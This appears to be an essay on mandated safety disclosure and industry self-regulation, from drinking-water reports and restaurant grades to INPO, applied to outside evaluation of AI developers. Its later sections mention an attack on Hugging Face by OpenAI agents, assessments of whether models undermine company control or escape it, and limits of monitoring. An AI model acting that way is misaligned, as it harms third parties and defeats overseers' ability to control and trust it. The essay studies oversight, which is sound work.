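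Water suppliers are local monopolies, so customers could hardly punish a bad one by going elsewhere. Switching to bottled water barely affects sales, because households drink so little of the water they buy. Bennear and Olmstead, in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, therefore thought that suppliers were responding to political pressure, or the fear of it. They doubted that managers had learned anything from compiling the reports, because suppliers already had to monitor their water and report violations to the state.

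Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used national data on more than 46,000 suppliers and found that health violations fell by about 33 per cent after disclosure. The improvement lasted at least four years. Mailing the report to customers had no clear advantage over less direct methods, and suppliers responded in much the same way whatever their customers' income, race or politics. Pressure from angry customers would probably have produced more improvement where more people received the report or had the means to complain. Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that suppliers learned from the exercise and changed their procedures.

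That doesn't answer the earlier objection, because the suppliers already had the numbers. Perhaps managers see a year's failures differently when they have to put them into one public document. The mechanism isn't competition, and it may work even if nobody reads the document.

The 33 per cent figure is also less certain than it looks. Every community supplier had to compile a report starting in the same year, so there was no exempt group to compare them with. The same 1996 law made other changes, and Congress was spending about $1 billion a year on better treatment plants and pipes. The violation records are also incomplete. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported 76 per cent of health violations to the EPA.

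Suppliers had ways to avoid a violation without cleaning the water. Under the main rule on bacteria, a larger supplier broke the standard if more than 5 per cent of its samples in a month tested positive. With 3 positive samples out of 40, it would be over the limit:

3 ÷ 40 = 7.5 per cent

If it took 20 more samples and all were clean, it would escape:

3 ÷ 60 = 5 per cent

*Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 Massachusetts water suppliers, found that some took extra samples strategically, and that a significant number of further violations would otherwise have appeared. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because the sampling records were on paper. They did check whether suppliers were adding more disinfectant to kill bacteria, and so committing more violations for its possibly cancer-causing by-products, but found no sign of this.

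### The dispute over restaurant grades

Disclosure should work much better for restaurants than for water. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants A, B or C for hygiene, with the grade shown on a card in the window. A government inspector assesses the hygiene, anyone can understand the grade, and a diner who dislikes it can easily go to another restaurant.

The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores and led customers to respond to hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles in 1998 but rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. After statistical adjustment, they estimated that grading reduced these admissions by about 20 per cent.

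Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades, from New York to South Korea. Participants cited the Los Angeles finding on illness in 61 per cent of the policy debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Ho and colleagues came to question the finding while designing a randomised trial of grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They found that hospital admissions varied too much from year to year to reveal even a 20 per cent effect, and wondered how the Los Angeles study had detected one.

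Jin and Leslie had used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended these to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous. The longer record revealed one of the largest *Salmonella* outbreaks in the state's history. It hit Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch, and was fading just as the grades arrived. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, had almost the same experience:

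| *Salmonella* cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis on the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. The researchers found effects as large as those in Los Angeles, though none of these other counties had changed its grading policy.

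They also found a fault in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had compared food-borne admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for digestive illnesses that don't come from food, such as ulcers, which hygiene grades shouldn't affect. A full version of this method takes the change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles minus the change elsewhere, then subtracts the same difference for other digestive illnesses. But Jin and Leslie's model gave the comparison area a single trend for both kinds of illness.

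The shortcut matters because the two kinds were moving in opposite directions. In the rest of Southern California, food-borne admissions changed by −0.19 and other digestive admissions by +0.09. (These are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when they are small.) The original model replaced both with an average of −0.05. Using Southern California as the comparison area, it gives

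(−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.29

which looks like a fall of about a quarter in food poisoning. With separate trends for the two kinds of illness, the result is

(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

and the effect is gone.

With the correction alone, an effect of roughly the original size remains in the 1995 to 1999 data if the comparison area is the whole of California. The effect shrinks by about half, and is no longer distinguishable from zero, once the analysis includes *Campylobacter*, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning. The original result therefore depended heavily on *Salmonella* cases, which the egg outbreak had increased.

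In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They agreed that the decline in Los Angeles was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but showed that it was pronounced compared with central and northern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles may have made restaurants in nearby counties cleaner too. Some spillover is possible, since chains operate across county lines. But the outbreak is the better explanation, because illness in the nearby counties began to fall before any restaurant had a grade card, and Ho and colleagues tested for spillovers and found no significant sign of them.

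The grades may still have prevented some illness. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions a year for *Salmonella*, and in a working-paper version Ho and colleagues warned that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect. They also did not dispute that inspection scores rose and that diners paid attention. A later study, *Digitizing Disclosure*, supports the finding about diners. It reports that when the review site Yelp showed San Francisco's hygiene scores, people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to others, and a prominent warning cut it by a further 9 per cent.

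The weak point may instead be the inspections. The Transparency Policy Project cites evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time, that grades inflated in San Diego, and that New York's inspectors scored restaurants inconsistently. An inspector who knows that a B will drive customers away may find it easier to give an A, so scores can rise without any improvement in the kitchens.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

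American mine inspectors had posted their findings on a government website since 2000, but few people visited it. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks, which required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The companies also had to announce, within four business days, any order an inspector issued because of imminent danger.

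The information was not new, so the law provides an unusually clear test of whether it matters who reads a result. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies under this duty with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. After the law took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent more at the mines under the duty, and injuries fell by 13 per cent more. The injury figure is more convincing because the new disclosures consisted almost entirely of citations, and a company that only wanted to improve its published record could have concentrated on those.

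Two findings by Christensen and colleagues suggest that registered companies, which tend to be more prominent, were not just reacting to public anger about the disaster. Trends in the two groups did not differ in the decade before the law. The groups also did not respond differently to a 2006 mine-safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine.

Coal mines under the duty produced less for each hour of work, which added labour costs of about 0.9 per cent of revenue, or $900,000 a year for a mine with sales of $100 million. Whether preventing injuries justified that cost depends on how serious the injuries would have been.

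When a company announced an imminent-danger order, its shares fell by 0.41 per cent on average, or about $4 million for a company worth $1 billion. Mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. Investors reacted less when the same kind of citation appeared only on the government website. This fits the idea that managers made mines safer to protect the share price, though they may instead have been embarrassed to show shareholders the record.

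### Crash tests and the redesign of cars

Cars come closest to a race to the top. The US government has crash-tested new cars and published the results since the late 1970s. It ran the tests at 35 miles an hour when the legal standard was 30. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, began rating cars in a different test, in which 40 per cent of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. It rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

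Disclosure works well at every step here. The testers take the measurements themselves, so a carmaker can't distort the figures. Buyers know what "poor" means and can usually find a similar car with a better rating. Manufacturers have advertised good ratings and redesigned their cars, with front ends that absorb more of the crash and stiffer compartments that keep their shape around the driver. Few models earned a good rating at first, but within about fifteen years nearly all new ones did.

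In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier, as when a car clips a tree. The impact misses the main structures that makers had strengthened for the older test. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, only three were rated good or acceptable. Makers responded again by lengthening bumper beams and strengthening door pillars.

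Some carmakers had strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating for the passenger side. IIHS then began rating that side as well, and carmakers fixed the weakness. Competition had made cars safer in the crashes that testers measured, and it continued to do so only because they kept looking for dangers their tests had missed.

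Data on deaths give some support to the ratings. IIHS found that a driver in a car with a good rating in the 1995 test was 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a car with a poor one. For the 2012 test the difference was 12 per cent. Drivers who choose highly rated cars may be more careful, and airbag rules and other technology also saved lives, so competition over ratings can't explain the whole decline in deaths. But soon after a test exposed a weakness, several manufacturers made physical changes that no law required, as one would expect in a race to the top.

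The people who benefit from a good crash rating are the people who buy the car. Pedestrians don't choose the vehicle that hits them, and American pedestrian deaths rose by about 80% between 2009 and 2022, while cars got better at protecting their occupants. The people exposed to the most serious dangers from AI are more like pedestrians than drivers. A customer who buys a model to write software gains little from its refusal to help someone else make a weapon.

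### Do people use the information?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think these successes are exceptions. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that legislators like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends almost nobody, but that it usually fails because people don't read what they receive. Those who do read it often can't understand it or don't want to make the decision it is meant to help with. Each new notice also draws attention away from the others. Shorter notices help little, in their view, because a mortgage or a medical treatment remains complicated however simply someone describes it.

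Ho and colleagues point out that even these critics, who called disclosure a "spectacular failure", once treated the Los Angeles restaurant grades as a prime example of how simplification could work. The critics later expressed doubts about the size of the reported fall in illness.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil accept that much disclosure fails. They argue that it can work when the information reaches people as they make a decision, in a form that fits how they already decide, and when firms can see that people's choices have changed. Their model case was restaurant grades, based on the Los Angeles evidence. The re-examination by Ho and colleagues therefore weakens their best example, but crash-test ratings fit their conditions very well.

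The two sides partly have different readers in mind. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is strongest where an ordinary person has to make an unfamiliar choice alone. The mine-safety law did not depend on such people, because fund managers read financial reports for a living. In the water study, nobody may have needed to read anything. AI developers' safety reports run to many pages of technical detail, and their likely readers are journalists, researchers, large business customers and rival firms. The critique gives little reason to doubt that these readers can understand a report, but it does give good reason not to rely on the public.

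### Publishing results and publishing plans

In all five cases, the public saw results: pounds of chemicals released by factories, water standards broken, restaurant grades, mine safety citations and damage to crash-test dummies. The AI laws also make developers publish plans, called safety frameworks, which are less likely to set off the same chain of events.

A water supplier with ten violations has plainly done worse than one with two. To compare two safety frameworks, a reader has to judge whether each set of precautions would work, which regulators with full access to a firm's records have often failed to do. Even specialists who rate AI companies disagree about how to rank them. A carmaker can advertise a good crash rating without taking on any further obligation, but under California's law a large developer that publishes a demanding framework has to follow it or risk a fine. A vague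 framework reduces that risk, and readers may not notice that it is vague.

Plans have the large advantage of coming before any harm. A water report lists last year's contamination, and an inspector issues a citation after finding a hazard. Waiting for equivalent figures on AI-assisted biological attacks would mean waiting for attacks to happen. Crash tests produce results in a laboratory before a driver gets hurt, and testing models for dangerous capabilities before release could do something similar. California already requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But each developer chooses its own tests, as if every carmaker picked the barrier and speed for its own crash tests and then reported the results to buyers.

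## Industry-run safety programmes in chemicals and nuclear power

Companies can understand rivals' safety records that most customers could not, and an accident at one company may hurt the others. The American chemical and nuclear power industries each set up a shared safety programme after a disaster. The nuclear programme seems to have worked much better, though it kept its results from the public.

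### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People who did not live near the plants did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to repair its reputation alone. According to Nash, American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

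The association's roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals, and each had to adopt Responsible Care to remain a member. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products and relations with neighbours. This was much like management-based regulation, with a trade association in place of the state. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

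In the early years, nobody outside a company had to check whether it followed the codes. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had expelled none. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another. The association took an approach that one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", relying on advice and on the embarrassment of being seen at meetings to lag behind.

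### Members improved more slowly

King and Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory. Their sample had 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, based on the size of spill that triggers emergency rules. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They estimated each plant's expected annual releases from its size and its branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected releases, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

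Members' scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after 1990. The faster progress came from non-members, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before.

The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. But that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little power to detect a gap. The study is better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed it. Members may also have reported their releases more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier.

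King and Lenox attribute the result to the benefits of membership. A heavy polluter gains the most from joining because membership makes it look like its more careful competitors. If it has an accident, it can also tell a court that it was following accepted industry practice. Outsiders can't see which members carry out the programme, so a company that does nothing benefits just as much from membership. The careful companies also get less credit for their efforts because all members look the same.

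Members in 1990 polluted more than other companies, after allowing for size and products. That is only weak evidence that polluters joined for the reputation, because companies already in the association had to adopt the programme to stay in it. King and Lenox also found no sign of heavy polluters rushing to join later. There is stronger evidence that members made no special effort once they had joined.

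### Certification and accidents

The industry later replaced the codes with a management system, and from 2005 it required members to be certified by an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant average effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit, but the emissions result is harder to explain this way. A likely reason for it is that an auditor can certify a management system without requiring the plant to meet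 any particular emissions limit.

Responsible Care may have reduced accidents more than pollution, even before certification. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership reduced accidents. To account for differences between companies that join and those that don't, they used pressure from pollution regulators, which affects whether a company joins but should not affect accidents at a particular plant. Managers have good reason to use what they learn from other members about preventing accidents, because an explosion can destroy a company's own equipment and kill its own workers, while legal emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

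The programme also seems to have reassured investors. Before it began, an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others in related businesses. Afterwards these losses became much smaller, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, in which King calls the programme a success "from a financial perspective". If accidents became rarer, investors may have been right to worry less. But a company that loses less when a competitor has an accident has less reason to make that competitor careful. King and Lenox add that an association set up to protect a reputation can try to improve public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

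### Inspections by other companies' engineers

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to meeting the government's. That December, the power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes how INPO worked three decades later, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

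INPO sent about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent staff and a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest worked at other companies' plants and came just for that inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. There it examined maintenance, training and how staff dealt with mistakes, and watched operators work in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

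INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and INPO congratulated those companies in front of everyone at dinner. A former head of one company's nuclear operations compared this to winning an Academy Award.

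The grades also affected what companies paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners run jointly to cover damage to their own sites, could see the grades and charged less for plants with good ones. It also required companies to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no company had ever tried to do without INPO.

Inspections of this quality are expensive. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, or nearly $1 million for each reactor. It paid its experts about as much as the industry did, which government agencies often can't do.

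INPO could not close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could. From 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and extra inspectors, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a restart plan, INPO convened a panel of industry figures, which condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed study of INPO, Joseph Rees considers its self-regulation surprisingly successful. He has elsewhere called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox think the threat of NRC action may explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

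### Did INPO make reactors safer?

After the 1980s, American nuclear plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and their rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission partly credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body. But every operator belonged to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did in chemicals. Federal inspections and longer experience with the same reactors could also account for much of the improvement.

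Changes in reactor ownership provide a better test of how market competition affects safety. From the late 1990s, price-regulated power companies sold about half of the country's reactors to firms that sell electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the others and found that safety improved and the plants generated more power after the sales. In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) explains that a safety incident can force a costly shutdown, which gives owners in competitive markets a strong reason to prevent one.

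INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups, so neither body's existence can explain the difference. The result suggests that the desire for profit can encourage plant owners to operate safely when carelessness quickly interrupts sales. It is less reassuring about very rare disasters, which an owner might never experience. Wolak and Taylor warn that changes in the electricity industry have created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances, and that safety regulation may have to change too.

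In 2002, serious damage was discovered in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Neither INPO nor the NRC had prevented it, and the NRC had put the plant in its best category shortly before the discovery. According to StoneTurn's (2011) study of safety in the nuclear industry, later reviews concluded that the plant and the regulator could have prevented the near-disaster by following established procedures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and asks whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

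### The case against secret grades

People living near a nuclear plant could not normally find out its INPO grade. INPO argues that staff speak more freely when their words stay private. Its former president, James Ellis, listed confidentiality among the things that hold companies to account, alongside grades, industry pressure and insurance rates. Even Rees had to get INPO's documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a plant owner that is subject to freedom of information law because it is a federal agency.

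In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for another kind of INPO document, reports on the causes of safety incidents. A federal appeals court rejected the request by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). The majority held that the government may keep commercial information secret if a company supplies it voluntarily and would not normally publish it. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that the reports would help the public judge how well the NRC was doing its job.

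Some of the pressure for openness came from inside the industry. A review commissioned by the power companies in 1985 recommended naming the best plants and those that needed special attention. StoneTurn reports that this was the review's only recommendation that the industry rejected. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, also called for publicly naming plants that persistently performed badly.

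There is some case for keeping INPO's grades secret. Restaurant inspectors appear to have become more lenient once their grades could drive customers away, and INPO's inspectors might too if a bad grade could start a campaign to close a plant. But INPO could publish its final grades and still keep candid interviews private. StoneTurn thinks publishing the conclusions would give INPO more power over its members. It would also let outsiders check whether a low grade leads to improvement, which they must now take largely on trust.

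### Why nuclear companies disciplined one another

Before Three Mile Island, each power company behaved like "an island unto itself", in a phrase Rees quotes. The accident showed that they would all suffer for one company's mistake. Public reaction kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades. All the companies also depended on the same regulator for permission to operate.

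Nuclear companies also shared some of the financial risk. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they help pay for harm to the public from an accident at any one plant. Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the companies founded INPO. He probably overstates the arrangement's importance, because the Act also limits what they have to pay. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the required insurance at about $660 million, far less than a major accident could cost.

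The chemical companies also shared a reputation, so a shared reputation alone can't explain why INPO was stricter. Nuclear power had far fewer companies, and in INPO's early years most of them did not compete for customers, so a company in Pennsylvania gained nothing when one in Ohio had to close a reactor. King concludes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from a government or campaign groups to discipline members.

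### Would AI developers police one another?

Frontier developers have some of the same reasons to worry about their competitors' safety as nuclear power companies had. There are even fewer of them, and most people probably know little about how their safety practices differ. If one company's model helped someone kill thousands of people, legislators would be unlikely to restrict that company alone. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was far less serious, yet it led to calls for a stronger SB 53, which would bind every large developer.

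However, AI developers sell similar products and many customers can switch quickly, so a company can gain business from a rival's failure. Such a failure can also help a company that presents itself as the safe choice, as Anthropic does. That company might not want a common programme that gave all its competitors the same safety credential. The legal consequences of an accident may also be limited to one company, since California's attorney general sued only OpenAI over the July attack.

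Which effect is larger depends on the accident. Take some made-up figures. A rival has a 2 per cent chance of a disaster next year that would bring laws costing each other developer $5 billion, but would also send each of them $1 billion of the rival's business. Preventing it is worth

0.02 × ($5 billion − $1 billion) = $80 million

to each of them. If the accident were milder and the new laws cost each of them only $500 million, the result would be

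0.02 × ($0.5 billion − $1 billion) = −$10 million

and they would profit from letting it happen. Developers would then have the least reason to stop the smaller failures, which could warn them of a larger one. Even when prevention pays, each may leave the work to the others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, counts this free riding among the main challenges for industry programmes.

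INPO's inspections would also be hard to copy in AI. When the oil spill commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, a federal regulator warned that companies might not want inspectors to see confidential technology. Reactors were more standardised than drilling technology, and their owners had fewer secrets to keep from one another. An engineer on loan from Google to inspect OpenAI could learn training methods worth a great deal to Google. Hiring permanent inspectors with no ties to any developer could reduce that problem, but the inspection body would need to match the salaries that developers pay.

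AI developers also lack INPO's means of enforcement. Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires them to insure one another, and the companies that promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks gained no power to inspect a signatory that failed to publish one.

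## Outside checking and minimum standards for AI developers

An outside body can check whether an AI developer followed its safety programme (compliance), whether the programme is good enough (adequacy), and whether the results the developer reports are true (accuracy). Suppose a developer promises that two biologists will test whether each new model helps with weapons, and later reports that a model gave them no help. To check compliance, the outside body would look for proof that the biologists did the work. To check adequacy, it would assess whether two biologists could find what a determined attacker would find. To check accuracy, it would read the transcripts to see whether the model gave any help.

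A company that passes one check can still fail another. The auditor who rated Jensen Farms "superior" used a scheme that did not account for a missing safeguard, and German supervisors approved bank models that later understated risk. SB 53 makes compliance a legal duty for large AI developers but does not provide for inspections, so outside checking in the United States still depends mostly on what the companies allow.

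### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its own policy. METR mainly checks the reports' accuracy, by assessing whether the evidence supports the level of risk that Anthropic states.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of Anthropic's weaker models, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR published two versions of the review, and the second took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Outside criticism therefore seems to have led to some corrections, but the second version still found the claim inadequately supported.

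The next risk report covered Anthropic's models as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim for METR that these models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

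A conclusion that depends on a model's limits no longer holds once the company builds a more capable model. A reader who saw only that METR agreed the risk was low would not know this.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions before publication. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critical review appear. But if a company vetoes a review, outsiders may never learn that it existed, so published reviews could give too favourable a picture.

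In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was literally consistent with that number, but "roughly two" would have been more informative, which only someone who had seen both versions could point out.

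METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, so METR's influence on the decision is hard to judge.

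### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may come from models that a company uses only internally. The risk also depends on company procedures that someone testing a finished model from outside can't see, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.

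METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates how limited the older kind of access could be. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The company announced the first such arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now work in its offices and use its internal tools. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

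OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
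- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and correct training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and he thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Transluce agrees that its own access falls short, calling it "not comparable" to an employee's.

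Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object most to the limits on whom assessors can talk to. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

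That may happen, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. But for now, an employee who notices a broken promise has no easy way to tell an assessor privately. The announced tasks concern models, tests and monitoring. None of the four organisations has the stated job of checking whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, which was the issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

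| Arrangement | Main question | Who pays | Who chooses | What assessors may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 | Accuracy | METR worked unpaid | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Anthropic's answers and scores, plus ten days with the model | A summary that Anthropic could edit |
| METR inside Anthropic | Compliance and accuracy | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Findings, after narrow redactions |
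| Accenture inside Anthropic | Accuracy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR | Less than METR |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Adequacy of tests | Transluce works unpaid, and OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI approves each person | Selected models, tests and records | A report after redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |

### Redactions, delays and attestations

Anthropic can't veto what METR's embedded team publishes, but it can require certain redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of these terms. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

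That reason is hard to dismiss, because information about how AI speeds up AI research is useful both for judging the danger and for catching up with Anthropic, and publishing it could make the race more dangerous. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the conclusion. METR itself thought much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

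The redactions also depend on the subject. Earlier in the year METR had studied the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

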